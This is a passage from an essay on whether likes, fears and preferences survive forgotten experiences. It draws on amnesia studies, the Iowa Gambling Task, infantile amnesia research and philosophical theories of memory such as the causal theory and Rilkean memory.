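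The patients remembered the candidates' positions poorly, even though liking a candidate should have helped them guess his views. But they voted after a distraction rather than days later, so the study shows that their opinions outlasted their memories but not how long the opinions lasted.

Coronel applies the result to ordinary elections. Fifty years of surveys have found that many Americans remember very little about where candidates stand, and he suggests that they may still be able to pick the one who shares their views. This is reassuring only if most of what shaped their opinions was relevant. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the candidates' positions and little else. In a real campaign, a voter's opinion of a candidate may also reflect his voice, his advertisements and a rumour that later proved false. If she has forgotten all these, she can't separate their influence from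 that of his policies. She also can't easily reconsider if he changes his position on taxes, because she no longer knows whether taxes were the reason she disliked him.

### Preferences that seemed to follow forgotten choices

People's choices may also change what they like. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and then let them choose one of two that they had rated about equally. Afterwards they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, rejecting something you like is uncomfortable, so you persuade yourself that you never liked it much. Daryl Bem proposed instead that people infer what they like from what they have done. Both explanations seem to require people to remember the choice.

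Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested this with 12 amnesic patients and 12 healthy people of similar age. Six patients had Korsakoff's syndrome and six had damage to the inner temporal lobes. Everyone ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked. After a few minutes of naming American cities, they chose which pair of prints they would rather hang at home, the two they had ranked 4th and 10th or the two they had ranked 6th and 12th. The researchers hid this choice among five others that involved new prints. After naming foreign cities, everyone ranked the original prints again.

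The patients moved the prints they had chosen up by an average of 1.13 places and the rejected ones down by 1.20, so the gap between them grew by 2.33 places. In the healthy group, the gap grew by 1.98 places. It hardly changed in either group for a second set of prints that had started at the same ranks but had not been part of any choice.

The patients did not seem to remember choosing. When asked whether they had chosen or rejected particular prints, they were right 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the healthy group was right 91% of the time. The 44% is a rough figure because it is based on only about a dozen prints. The researchers counted only prints that people had correctly picked out as part of the choice, and the 12 patients, with four prints each, picked out only a quarter of them.

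Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can change their preferences to fit a choice without remembering the choice. They acknowledged that the preferences might have changed at the moment of choosing, when even the patients still knew what they were doing. That would fit the updating rule well, because choosing a print would count as a small good experience with it, and the patient could then forget the choice but keep the higher value.

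### The statistical objection

In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that the gap between chosen and rejected items can grow even if nobody's preferences change. The argument, as Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) explain in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, is that a rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a thing, and a choice provides more information about it.

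Suppose a woman's true liking for one print is 7 out of 10 and for another is 5, but on the day of the test she happens to rate both at 6. If she is asked to choose between them, she will probably pick the one she truly prefers. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be closer to 7 and 5. Her liking for the prints hasn't changed, but the gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to about 2, which makes it look as if choosing caused the increase.

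The second set of prints in the 2001 experiment doesn't solve the problem. Those prints had the same starting ranks, but nobody had chosen between them, so the researchers had no extra information about which ones each person really liked more. The objection is particularly strong for people who chose the pair they had ranked lower overall, which happened about a third of the time, because their first rankings are especially likely to have been misleading.

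One solution is to have some people, or the same people with other items, give both ratings before they choose. The choice can't have influenced either rating, so any growth in the gap must come from the statistical effect. Researchers can then see whether the gap grows more when the choice comes between the ratings.

Chammat and colleagues did this with pictures of holiday destinations. They tested 12 healthy people and 12 patients with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory loss was milder than that of most amnesic patients described so far. When the patients made their choices after the first rating and before the second, the gap grew a lot, as it had in 2001. But for choices they had forgotten, it grew just as much when they gave both ratings before choosing. In both groups, choosing seemed to widen the gap further only when people remembered their choices.

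The researchers concluded that choosing changes a preference only if the person remembers the choice. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against the 2001 result. They counted a choice as remembered if the person correctly labelled both destinations as chosen or rejected. Someone guessing would do this 25% of the time, and the patients did so 26.8% of the time. If the patients remembered some choices and guessed the rest, they remembered only about 2.4% of them, and about nine in ten of their "remembered" choices were correct guesses. The researchers recognised this problem and repeated the analysis, counting only correct answers that the patient was sure of, and got the same result.

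The pattern may also have arisen because preferences produced the apparent memories, rather than the reverse. A patient who has forgotten a choice will probably say that she chose whichever place she now likes more. If choosing a place had made her like it more, she would tend to answer correctly, perhaps confidently, and the researchers would count the choice as remembered. Choices that had not changed her preferences would more often count as forgotten.

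Other researchers have answered Chen and Risen's objection by using choices that reveal nothing about what people like. In blind-choice experiments, people choose without seeing which option is which. Johansson and colleagues tricked people into believing they had chosen a face they had not, and people came to prefer that face, which earlier liking can't explain. Sharot and colleagues compared choices made between the ratings with choices made after them, and found an effect after two and a half years. Chammat and colleagues criticise several of these studies. In one blind-choice experiment, for example, liking clearly rose for chosen items, but the overall gap between chosen and rejected items grew only marginally.

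So choosing something can probably change how much people like it, but Lieberman's patients no longer provide good evidence that this happens when they forget the choice. A blind choice would be a fairer test for severely amnesic patients. A patient could pick one of two sealed envelopes, see which print was inside, and rate both prints after forgetting the envelopes.

The objection doesn't apply to the voting study or Johnson's experiment with the good man and the bad man. In both, the researchers decided in advance which person the patients should prefer, so they did not have to infer it from the patients' choices.

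### A game with two good decks and two bad ones

Since a value can be so simple, patients who can keep one value should be able to keep four. Researchers have tested this with the Iowa Gambling Task, which Bechara and colleagues designed in the 1990s for people with ventromedial prefrontal damage. Players start with a loan and pick 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also bring a loss, and nobody tells the players which decks are better.

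The payoffs below combine the descriptions in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* and *Contextual Factors Affecting Risky Decision Making*.

| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

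Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much per card. Healthy players usually try them, lose money and gradually move to C and D.

The updating rule could handle this game by giving each deck its own value in dollars, with a learning rate of 0.3 as before. If the single large loss in decks B and D comes on the tenth card, B has a value of about $96 after nine cards and D about $48, so B looks twice as good. The tenth card lowers B to about −$278 and D only to about −$26. If deck C has a loss of $50 on every second card, its value soon settles between $21 and $29. Deck A, with losses of $250 equally often, settles between −$47 and −$3.

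Two more cards bring D's value back above zero. A player who usually picked the deck with the highest value, and occasionally tried the others, would therefore end up choosing mostly from C and D without needing to remember any individual card.

### Most amnesic patients failed to learn it

SL, the man with amnesia after a stroke, learned this game without remembering that he had played it. In 2006, Turnbull and Evans reported that he succeeded in each of three weekly sessions, although he did not recognise the examiner. Turnbull and colleagues also describe Mr A, a patient with Alzheimer's disease who chose better than chance over three weeks, although his memory for recent events was very poor.

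SL succeeded in all three weeks, but he seems to have learned the game afresh each time. The researchers changed the pattern of payoffs between sessions, so values left over from the previous week could have misled him. His success shows flexibility, but it isn't evidence that he kept anything from one week to the next, because the evaluations only had to last for one session.

Larger studies had much less encouraging results. In *Decision-making in amnesia*, Gutbrod, Krouzel and colleagues (2006) gave 11 patients 100 cards each, and only the two mentioned earlier developed a preference. Even those two may have done so by chance. By the usual 5% standard, a group of 11 people guessing would include at least two apparent learners about 10% of the time. In *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*, Gupta and Duff (2009) tested five patients with damage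 to the hippocampus on both sides, and none learned to prefer the good decks. Across the two studies, two of 16 patients succeeded.

SL and Mr A may be rare exceptions, or other patients may have failed for reasons unrelated to their amnesia. Five of Gutbrod's patients had damage to the basal forebrain and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The game was designed to detect damage to an area that overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. But the patients Gupta and Duff tested had hippocampal damage, so frontal damage is unlikely to be the general explanation.

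### Delay, recklessness and missing emotion

Gutbrod's team measured skin conductance, so their patients had to wait 10 seconds between cards, while SL did not. Without a delay, a patient might hold the last few results in mind and use them, much as H.M. could briefly hold a number in mind.

Gupta and Duff tested this by giving their patients the game twice, once with a six-second delay between cards and once without. Healthy people learned both times, but the patients didn't learn either time. The delay therefore doesn't explain why most patients fail, though SL might still have done worse with a delay.

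In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues (2016) examined K.C., a man with severe episodic amnesia who was profoundly unable to imagine his own future experiences. He too failed to learn which decks were good, and slightly preferred short-term gains. But on another gambling game, which did not depend on declarative memory, he was neither impulsive nor inclined to take risks. This is evidence against the possibility that people with amnesia are reckless because they can't imagine their own future well enough to care about later losses.

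K.C. is only one patient, but the choices of other patients with hippocampal damage also suggest that they were not being reckless. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* notes that these patients did not prefer any deck, while patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage tend to prefer the decks with high gains and high risks, as reckless players would.

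Gutbrod's patients sweated differently after large and small punishments, so the losses did affect them emotionally. But they didn't respond more strongly before picking from a bad deck than before picking from a good one. Healthy players did develop this difference, but only long after they had started to choose well, so it can't be what first led them to the good decks.

### What the updating rule takes for granted

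The rule assumes that the player attaches each result to the right deck. This may be hard, because a player who has just lost $1,250 has to connect the loss with one of four decks that look much alike. Boswell only had to link his experiences to three people with different faces and manners.

*The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* reviews evidence that hippocampal damage makes it hard to form arbitrary links of this kind, such as between a face and the scene behind it, even over a few seconds. A patient could then react normally to every loss and still not learn which decks the losses came from. That would fit both the normal sweating after punishments and the lack of preference between decks.

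It might also explain SL, who could recognise word pairs that he never managed to recall. If he could still link the words in a pair, he may also have been able to link losses with decks. Researchers could test this by giving the same word pairs to patients who fail at the game. They could also put a different face on each deck, which should help the patients if linking is the problem.

Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Turnbull and colleagues point out that amnesic patients have done fairly well at predicting the weather from cards that are only partly reliable. In that task, the experimenter tells them after each guess whether it was right. In the gambling game, a card can bring a gain and a loss at once, and the player has to combine them into one result before applying the rule.

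Deck B is especially misleading because nine of its ten cards bring only a gain. Someone who learned how often each deck brought losses, but not how large they were, would like B and D equally and prefer both to A and C. The hippocampal patients had no such preference, so this kind of learning probably doesn't explain their failure.

The patients who failed may learn too slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the values of B and D would differ by only about $5 after ten cards from each, although D is better by $50 a card. A game of 100 cards gives a player about 25 from each deck, which might not be enough. Boswell had a week to get to know three people, and these patients might also succeed if they could play for a week, provided that the payoffs stayed the same.

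The hippocampus may also help people learn or use the values themselves. Palombo, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal contributions to value-based learning*, note that such learning is usually associated with the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, but that the hippocampus seems to contribute to some decisions about value. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* compared six amnesic patients with 14 healthy people and found that the patients' timing was abnormal even in simple value-based choices. A patient might therefore have learned roughly what each deck is worth and still have trouble comparing four decks.

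Healthy players may not rely on running values alone. Bechara and his colleagues argued that people make good choices before they know which strategy is best. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked players more detailed questions and found that most of those who chose well could say something useful about the decks. By the fiftieth card, most could correctly identify the good decks. Gutbrod and his colleagues also concluded, from their patients' failure, that learning a preference in this game requires explicit memory of earlier wins and losses.

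The players' answers don't establish that conclusion. A player who says that deck C is good may only be reporting its current value, without remembering any of the cards he drew, just as one of Johnson's patients could say which man he liked. Turnbull and colleagues report that healthy people perform about as well as usual in a much faster version of the game, which leaves little time to reason about each card. The evidence for the conclusion would be stronger if players who remembered more individual cards chose better than players who rated the decks the same but remembered fewer.

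Johnson's and Coronel's amnesic patients apparently kept a running evaluation, so the gambling results don't show that amnesia makes this impossible. The results suggest that patients can form one much more easily when its object is distinctive and the evidence about it is mostly consistent. People who are consistently kind or consistently cold meet both conditions. A man who is pleasant on most days and occasionally cruel is more like deck B, so patients would probably find him harder to evaluate.

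Even if a patient kept a running value for such a man, it might not protect her. In the earlier example, one cruel meeting lowered a woman's opinion from 0 to −0.30. Three mildly pleasant meetings (r = 0.2 each) would bring it back above zero. A woman who remembered the cruelty could still avoid him.

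## Early childhood, which almost everyone has forgotten

Healthy adults also cannot remember part of their lives. Most people's first memory of a particular event dates from around age three or four, and psychologists use Freud's term, infantile amnesia, for the gap before it. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that research on emotional learning in amnesic patients may help explain this gap. The gap is also a useful check on that research, because brain injury cannot explain why a healthy adult has kept a taste or a fear but forgotten acquiring it.

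### What infants learn

Babies learn in several non-declarative ways long before the age of anyone's first memory. *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy* (Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe, 2025) reports that newborns can acquire conditioned responses and that babies learn from the results of their own actions by three months. Researchers have documented skill learning at nine months, though it probably starts earlier.

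In one experiment, a researcher hangs a mobile above a baby and counts how often the baby kicks, then ties a ribbon from the baby's ankle to the mobile so that kicking moves it. Later the researcher puts the baby back under the mobile with the ribbon untied and counts the kicks again. Babies of three and six months kick more for this mobile than for a new one, even after 72 hours. But if the researcher changes the surroundings or parts of the mobile, they kick no more than they did before the training. They therefore seem to retain something about the occasion as well as the habit of kicking, though they can't tell us whether they remember it consciously.

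Children also lose early memories they could once describe. Peterson, Warren and Short (2011), in *Infantile amnesia across the years*, asked children aged 4 to 13 for their three earliest memories, and asked again two years later. The second time, the children's earliest memories dated from an age several months older than before, and the younger children were unlikely to give the same memories. The children could not recall many of the original memories even when the researchers gave hints. A girl of five may therefore describe a holiday she took at two, but be unable to recall it at seven.

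### Faces from preschool

In 1994, Newcombe and Fox showed nine- and ten-year-olds photographs of their former preschool classmates, mixed with photographs of strangers. They asked which faces the children recognised and measured the children's skin conductance.

After five years, the children recognised only 21% of their classmates, according to *Remembering versus knowing* (1995), but this was still better than chance. Chance in this kind of test is the rate at which the children say "yes" to strangers, rather than 50%, because a child who remembers nobody can say "no" to every face. If they said "yes" to 10% of strangers, for example, 21% would be evidence of some recognition. But 21% is still very low. Preschoolers recognise photographs of their current classmates more than 90% of the time, and adults tested by Bahrick and colleagues were right about 71% of their high-school classmates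 after 48 years.

The children's skin also responded more strongly to classmates than to strangers. The difference was about as large in children who recognised few classmates as in those who recognised more, so it did not seem to depend on conscious recognition.

In the five years between preschool and the test, some of the children may have met former classmates at a playground or seen them in a class photograph at home, which the researchers could not control. A stronger skin response also does not show whether the child liked or disliked the person. The study is good evidence that the children retained something about the faces, but not that they retained a like or dislike. To test for this, researchers could ask preschool teachers to record who is friends with whom, and years later ask the children which of two forgotten classmates they would rather sit next to.

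A smaller study found a similar pattern in younger children. Stormark (2004), in *Skin conductance and heart‐rate responses as indices of covert face recognition*, showed 12 children aged 26 to 48 months slides of former playmates from a nursery they had left. All 12 recognised their current playmates, so they understood the question, but only three recognised the former ones. As a group, they did not say "yes" to former playmates significantly more often than to strangers. Even so, their skin conductance rose more for former playmates than for strangers, and their hearts slowed more, which usually happens when something catches a person's attention. With only 12 children, Stormark could easily have missed a weak ability to recognise the faces.

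These traces can also fade. *Elementary school children's explicit and implicit memory for faces of preschool classmates* (1999) found that children made fewer mistakes matching photographs of former classmates' faces than other faces, but this advantage shrank over three years. The children were better at consciously recognising classmates they had spent more time with, but their advantage at matching did not depend on time together. This is some evidence that the two tests measure different kinds of memory.

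### Vanilla in formula and in ketchup

Haller and colleagues (1999) looked for an actual preference over a much longer period. German baby formula had often contained vanilla flavouring, so the researchers gave 133 people two ketchups to taste, one ordinary and one with added vanillin, the main flavour in vanilla. People rarely eat vanilla with ketchup, so the participants were unlikely to have learned to like the combination later. About 67% of those who had been bottle-fed preferred the vanilla ketchup, compared with 29% of those who had been breastfed.

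This is a large difference, but nobody had randomly assigned the babies to bottle or breast. Parents who bottle-fed may also have given their children more custard and vanilla ice cream as they grew up, which could have led to a taste for vanilla. Haller and colleagues also relied on people's reports of how their parents had fed them, and did not know which babies had drunk vanilla-flavoured formula. Random errors in this information would normally make a real difference look smaller, so they are less worrying than the differences between families.

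Comparing different kinds of formula avoids some of these problems. *Flavor experiences during formula feeding are related to preferences during childhood* describes tests of 104 young children several years after they had drunk formula. Fifty had drunk hydrolysate formula, which contains broken-down milk protein and tastes sour and bitter. Another 27 had drunk soy formula, and 27 had drunk ordinary milk formula. Compared with the milk group, the hydrolysate group was more likely to prefer sour juices, and the soy group preferred a bitter apple juice. Mothers in both groups were also more likely to report that their children liked broccoli.

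All these children had drunk formula, so differences between bottle-feeding and breastfeeding families cannot explain the results. But parents often choose hydrolysate or soy formula because ordinary milk disagrees with the baby, and such a child may go on eating unusual food for years. Researchers have avoided this problem in an experiment by changing what women drank during pregnancy or breastfeeding, and the babies later enjoyed foods with that flavour more. However, they tested the babies at weaning, so the experiment does not show that the preference lasts into adulthood.

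### Early shocks and adult fear in rats

Researchers can control nearly everything that happens to a laboratory rat between infancy and adulthood. In *Amnesia for early life stress does not preclude the adult development*, Poulos, Reger and colleagues (2014) used 19-day-old male rats. Rats that age have trouble remembering places. The researchers put some in a box and gave them 15 electric foot shocks over about an hour and a half. Other rats spent the same time in the box without shocks.

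About two months later, the researchers put the rats, now adults, back in the box. Frightened rats freeze, but the nine that had received shocks there hardly froze. Rats that are older when they go through the same procedure normally fear the box for life.

The researchers also gave each rat a single shock in a new box. The next day, the rats that had received shocks in infancy froze more in this second box than the seven that had not. The rats shocked in infancy had not reacted more strongly to the single shock, so greater sensitivity to pain does not explain the result. A second experiment, with six rats in each group, produced the same difference. In other tests, rats with early shocks spent less time in the exposed parts of a maze, a common sign of anxiety in rats, and had higher average levels of a stress hormone.

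The early shocks therefore seem to have made the rats learn new fears faster without leaving them afraid of the place where the shocks happened. Unlike Boswell's preferences, which were about three particular people, this change wasn't tied to anything specific. In the updating rule, it resembles a higher learning rate more than a stored value.

The rats may have kept one specific association, between the shocks and the smell of the cleaning fluid used in the box. In a separate test, seven rats that had been shocked early in life spent less time near that smell than seven that had not, though Poulos and colleagues call the aversion weak. The difference was statistically significant in only one of four trials. Even with no real aversion, at least one of four independent trials would reach the usual 5% standard about 19% of the time.

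*Acute early life stress alters threat processing in adult rats* reports a similar experiment with rats of both sexes, which received 15 shocks at 17 days old. They too learned fear more strongly as adults, but lost the new fear at a normal rate when the shocks stopped. But Poulos and colleagues describe work by Sullivan and others in which rats that received repeated shocks at 8 to 12 days old later learned fear *less* well than other rats. So even in rats, researchers would need to know quite precisely when an early shock happened to predict how it would affect the adult.

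It is also unclear whether the 19-day-old rats forgot anything, because Poulos and colleagues did not test them soon after the shocks. The rats may never have learned to fear the box. In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory used a drug to stop adult rats from forming a memory of the place where they received shocks, and those rats also learned later fears more strongly. So the effect does not require a memory of the place, whether or not the young rats briefly had one.

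### Whether the memories are gone or out of reach

In people, too, infantile amnesia could be a failure to store memories or a failure to retrieve them. The infant hippocampus may be too immature to form lasting memories, or it may form them and then lose them. Alternatively, some of the memories may still exist in an adult's brain, but nothing brings them to mind.

If an adult's memory of a frightening childhood event no longer exists, a fear that the event caused must be stored separately. If the memory still exists but the person cannot recollect it, the memory itself might be producing the fear.

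Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants*, tested whether the infant hippocampus can form memories. They scanned the brains of 26 infants aged four months to two years, who had to be awake and fairly still. Each infant saw a picture of a new face, object or scene, then about a minute later saw it again beside a new picture of the same kind. The researchers treated looking longer at the old picture as a sign that the infant remembered it.

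The hippocampus was more active when infants first saw the pictures that they later looked at longer. The effect was strongest towards the back of the hippocampus, the part most closely associated with episodic memory in adults. It was reliable only in infants over a year old, who made up half the group, according to Columbia News' *Why Don't We Remember Being a Baby* (2025). Poor scans do not seem to explain the difference, because the younger infants' visual brain areas responded as reliably as those of the older infants.

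This is evidence against the simplest version of the storage explanation, in which the hippocampus cannot form memories before about age three. Yates and her colleagues suggest that infantile amnesia has more to do with what happens to memories after they form. But a memory that lasts a minute may be gone in a week, so the experiment cannot show whether infants' memories later disappear or become inaccessible.

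The study also tested a very simple kind of memory. In *Episodic-like memory in infancy*, an article for the International Congress of Infant Studies, Yates points out that the infants had to remember only single pictures, not how the parts of an event fitted together. She adds that researchers have traditionally seen a preference for the familiar picture as a sign of incomplete learning, since infants who know a picture well tend to prefer a new one.

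The best evidence that early memories survive but can't be retrieved comes from rodents. Researchers have made adult animals recall experiences from infancy by using light to switch on brain cells that were active during those experiences, and strong reminders can also bring such memories back. Other rodent research supports the view that the brain fails to keep early memories. The young hippocampus produces many new cells, which may disrupt the connections that hold older memories. Both explanations could be true, with some memories lost and others stored but inaccessible.

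*Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting* (2026) links the start of lasting memory to the development of a region near the back of the brain that is connected to the hippocampus. It also cites evidence that early adversity can end infantile amnesia sooner. If this happens in people, some who had the most frightening early childhoods may remember more of those years than other people do, so researchers should not assume that everyone has forgotten the same years.

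### Why one episode is so hard to trace

Claparède knew which hand had held the pin, and Tranel and Damasio knew which woman had been cold to Boswell. Someone who studies an adult's fear of dogs rarely knows what caused it. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was two. She may have met hundreds of dogs since, and some of them may have frightened her. Under the updating rule with a learning rate of 0.3, 20 later meetings would leave less than a thousandth of the bite's original effect on her opinion of dogs. She may also have been a nervous child who would have feared dogs even without the bite.

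The bite could have led to the woman's fear of dogs even if it left no lasting fear itself. Perhaps her mother was so shaken that she pulled her daughter away from every dog for the next ten years. The woman would then have learned the fear from her mother, at an age she can remember.

Random assignment would solve part of this problem. A hospital could randomly assign one of two harmless scents to each room of its maternity ward, and researchers could ask the children 20 years later which they preferred. Later experiences should be similar in the two groups on average, so a clear difference in their preferences would have to come from the ward.

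Even then, the researchers could not say why any one person preferred a scent. In the ketchup study, suppose formula caused the whole difference that Haller and colleagues found and put nobody off vanilla. Of every 100 bottle-fed people, 67 would prefer the vanilla ketchup, but 29 of them would have preferred it anyway. The probability that formula caused a bottle-fed man's preference for vanilla ketchup would therefore be only 38 in 67, or about 57%, and the cause would be months of feeding rather than any single bottle.

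## Is the surviving disposition itself a memory?

If a man likes vanilla ketchup because of the formula he drank as a baby, many psychologists would call that preference a memory. Andonovski and Michaelian (2025), in *Memory*, define memory as a capacity that lets past experience shape behaviour, and they count conditioning as one of its non-declarative forms. In the broadest sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), any change in how someone tends to behave may count as memory if it results from experience.

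Philosophers have usually meant something narrower by "memory". They have mostly asked what it is to remember a particular event, and this man doesn't remember any bottle. A few, including Bertrand Russell, thought that only episodic memory should be called memory.

The two uses are compatible, since the same preference can be a memory in the first sense and not in the second. But the question is about more than how to use the word "memory". If a woman's fear of dogs is a memory of being bitten, she still remembers the bite itself in some way, whereas if the fear is only an effect, it is related to the bite much as a scar on her leg is.

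### The causal theory of remembering

In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published the account of remembering that most later philosophers have started from. Michaelian and Robins (2018) explain in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* that it has three conditions: the person experienced the event, she now represents it (by picturing or describing it, for example), and her experience caused the representation in the right way.

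Most of the difficulty lies in "the right way". Michaelian and Robins illustrate it with Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. Suppose the accident also makes him invent stories, and one happens to match the show perfectly. He experienced the show and now represents it accurately, but he is only imagining it, because the match is a coincidence.

Suppose instead that Roger described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane tells him about it afterwards. This time the show did cause Roger's representation, through Lane, but Roger has relearned what happened rather than remembered it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the causal link to run through a memory trace, a state inside Roger that the show produced. If Lane's description activates a trace of the show, Roger remembers it, however much prompting he needed.

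In a third version, someone hypnotises Roger at the show, which leaves him highly suggestible. Lane later describes the show to him, and Roger accepts the description partly because he is still suggestible. The show has left a lasting state in Roger that helps produce his representation of it, but that state contains no information about the show. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher said that the trace must itself represent the event and supply the content of what the person recalls.

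Martin and Deutscher compared a memory trace to the groove of a record, whose shape corresponds to the music. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, describes the view that we remember an event only to the extent that we retain a "structural analogue" of some aspect of it. Michaelian and Robins don't require a structural analogue, because few philosophers now think that mental representation works this way, but they still require the trace to have content.

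The theory doesn't require people to know that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher imagined a painter who paints a scene from his own past without realising it. On their theory, he remembers the scene. Some philosophers disagree, including Dorothea Debus, who argues that something is a genuine memory only if the person is disposed to take it into account when forming judgements about the past.

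### The hand, the photographs and the sadness

Claparède's patient, Boswell and the patients who watched sad films all meet the first condition, since they experienced the events, but they differ on the other two conditions.

Pulling a hand away doesn't represent a pinprick. The woman's remark about hidden pins comes closer, because it includes a detail of the real event. As the painter's case shows, she could have been remembering even though she refused to call it a memory. But the painter's picture shows a particular scene, whereas she mentioned only something that people sometimes do. If she was thinking of this doctor pricking her, then on the causal theory she remembered the prick without knowing it. Even then, only that thought would count as remembering, not her aversion.

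Boswell may well have thought that the warm character was his friend, but that thought represents a person rather than an event. His choice may also fail the third condition. Michaelian and Robins point out that the trace of one event has to be distinct from the traces of others, or nothing would determine which event the person remembers. Several pleasant meetings may have left Boswell with a single favourable evaluation and no separate trace of any of them.

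The sadness fails both conditions more clearly. A patient who is sad about nothing in particular represents no event. The patient who thought that her dog had died did represent one, but it had nothing to do with the music she had heard. The films caused the sadness, but moods take time to wear off, so it could have lasted without any trace of the films sustaining it. Like Roger's suggestibility, the sadness can be an after-effect that contains no information about the event.

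These failures might seem to depend on an old-fashioned idea of a trace. People partly reconstruct events when they remember them, and many philosophers have changed the theory to allow for this. John Sutton describes traces as overlapping patterns in a network, with no separate item for each event. Denis Perrin suggests that no content need pass from the experience to the memory, because perceiving a scene can just make it easier to reconstruct later. Kourken Michaelian goes furthest, dropping the causal link and treating remembering as just imagining the past.

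All three proposals relax the third condition, but they still concern representations of past events, so a bare aversion doesn't count as a memory under any of them. Under Michaelian's theory, someone with a head injury like those described earlier might count as remembering a forgotten crash if he accurately pieces it together, even though nothing from the crash itself survives in his mind. A lasting fear caused by the crash would not count.

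### Rilkean memory

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks there is a kind of memory without any such representation. In *Rilkean Memory* (2015), he named it after the poet Rainer Maria Rilke, who wrote of memories that have "changed into our very blood, into glance and gesture". He developed the idea in his book *Memory and the Self* (2016).

Rowlands distinguishes the act of remembering from what a person remembers. In a post for The Brains Blog's *Memory and the Self* series, he writes that the content of an episodic memory fades and eventually disappears, but the act of remembering survives in a changed form. It may become a bodily or behavioural disposition, which he calls an embodied Rilkean memory, or a feeling or mood, which he calls an affective one. Neither kind is declarative, since there is nothing in it to be true or false, and neither is procedural, since it isn't a skill. Either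 kind belongs to the person's past only because it descends from an episodic memory.

One of his examples is a runner with bad knees who adopts an odd gait to avoid pain and still runs that way years later, although he has forgotten the pain. Another is Mole in *The Wind in the Willows*, who catches a scent and feels it pulling at him before he realises that it comes from his old home. McCarroll (2017), in *Over and Beyond our Episodic Memories*, suggests a real case, a man in a care home who was grumpy and apathetic when carers woke him at nine each morning. He turned out to have been a milkman who had always got up at four. Once the staff let him get up earlier and have breakfast with the night shift, his behaviour changed completely.

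Rowlands argues that we should accept that Rilkean memories exist because they would explain how people's pasts continue to shape them after so much forgetting. He doesn't claim to have direct evidence for them. Trakas (2017), in *Mark Rowlands*, a review of the book, notes that this argument is slightly tricky because Rowlands also decides what features Rilkean memories have by asking what they would need to explain the past's continuing influence.

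The runner is a weak example. Michaelian's *Book Review* (2018) points out that simple conditioning could have changed his gait without any episodic memory. Even if he had to keep each pain in mind for a moment to adjust his stride, that would be short-term memory, whereas episodic memory is long-term. Michaelian also objects that running in a certain way is a fundamentally different kind of act from recalling something, so it is misleading to describe one as what remains of the other.

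McCarroll asks whether we need the new category, since philosophers already have habitual body memory, which covers much more than skills. The milkman could have developed his rhythm directly from years of getting up at four, even if he never thought back to a particular morning. Trakas similarly concludes that Rilkean memories are just habits and character traits. Rowlands might accept part of this, since he says in another post on The Brains Blog that a mood becomes a character trait when it is entrenched enough.

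Mole's case poses a different problem because he soon remembers his old home. The content of that memory must still have been stored while he felt the pull, so it may have been producing the feeling. McCarroll suggests that in such cases the content is only temporarily inaccessible. It is similarly unclear whether early childhood memories are gone or only inaccessible.

Amnesia strengthens the objections. Boswell could hardly have formed lasting episodic memories of the three characters, so his preferences cannot have come from such memories. By Rowlands's definition, the preferences are therefore not Rilkean memories, although they look much like the dislike a healthy man still feels for a colleague after forgetting their quarrel. If Boswell's preferences could form without an episodic memory, the healthy man's dislike may have too. This fits Squire's view that a fear and a memory of its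 cause form in parallel.

McCarroll doubts that anyone could test whether a particular habit or mood came from an episodic memory or straight from experience, because no content remains to show its origin. That seems right for a single case, but experimenters could test the general claim that remembering can leave lasting dispositions. They could give healthy people the same unpleasant encounter with someone, ask half of them to recall it each evening, and wait until both groups had forgotten it. If the first group still disliked the person more than the second did, recalling the encounter would have added to a dislike that outlasted the memory.

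Even this result would show only that remembering can produce a lasting dislike, not that the dislike is itself a memory. Rowlands concedes on The Brains Blog that some people may doubt that his Rilkean memories are memories, and says doubters can call them "Rilkean post-memories" if they like. He can accept either name because he mainly wants to explain how the past shapes a person, but this doesn't settle whether such a state is a memory.

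### What separates a memory from an effect

If every effect of experience were a memory, the word would cover nearly everything in the mind. The psychologist Stanley Klein uses this worry to argue that only episodic memory is really memory. Michaelian (2015), in *Opening the doors of memory*, replies that we can exclude most effects by requiring only that the causal link preserve something from the experience. A skill preserves a pattern of behaviour, for example, and knowledge of a fact preserves information. He favours a stricter test that counts only information a person encodes, stores and retrieves. R.B. recalled scenes from his life without feeling that they were his, and these recollections would count as memory under this test but not under Klein's.

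The phrase "preserves something" is vague, but some ordinary cases show what it might mean. Suppose a woman breaks her ankle in a fall that she later forgets, and the bone heals crooked. Her limp is an effect of the fall but not a memory in any sense, because she would limp the same way if she had been unconscious throughout. Trakas's example of an embodied Rilkean memory is her own curved spine, the result of bad posture while writing as a child. If the posture simply bent her spine, the curve is more like the crooked ankle.

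Now suppose the ankle healed perfectly, but the woman still favours it because she got used to doing so while it hurt. She learned this limp, so in the psychologists' sense it is a memory. But she learned it during weeks of painful walking, not during the fall, so it would be wrong to call it her body's memory of the fall.

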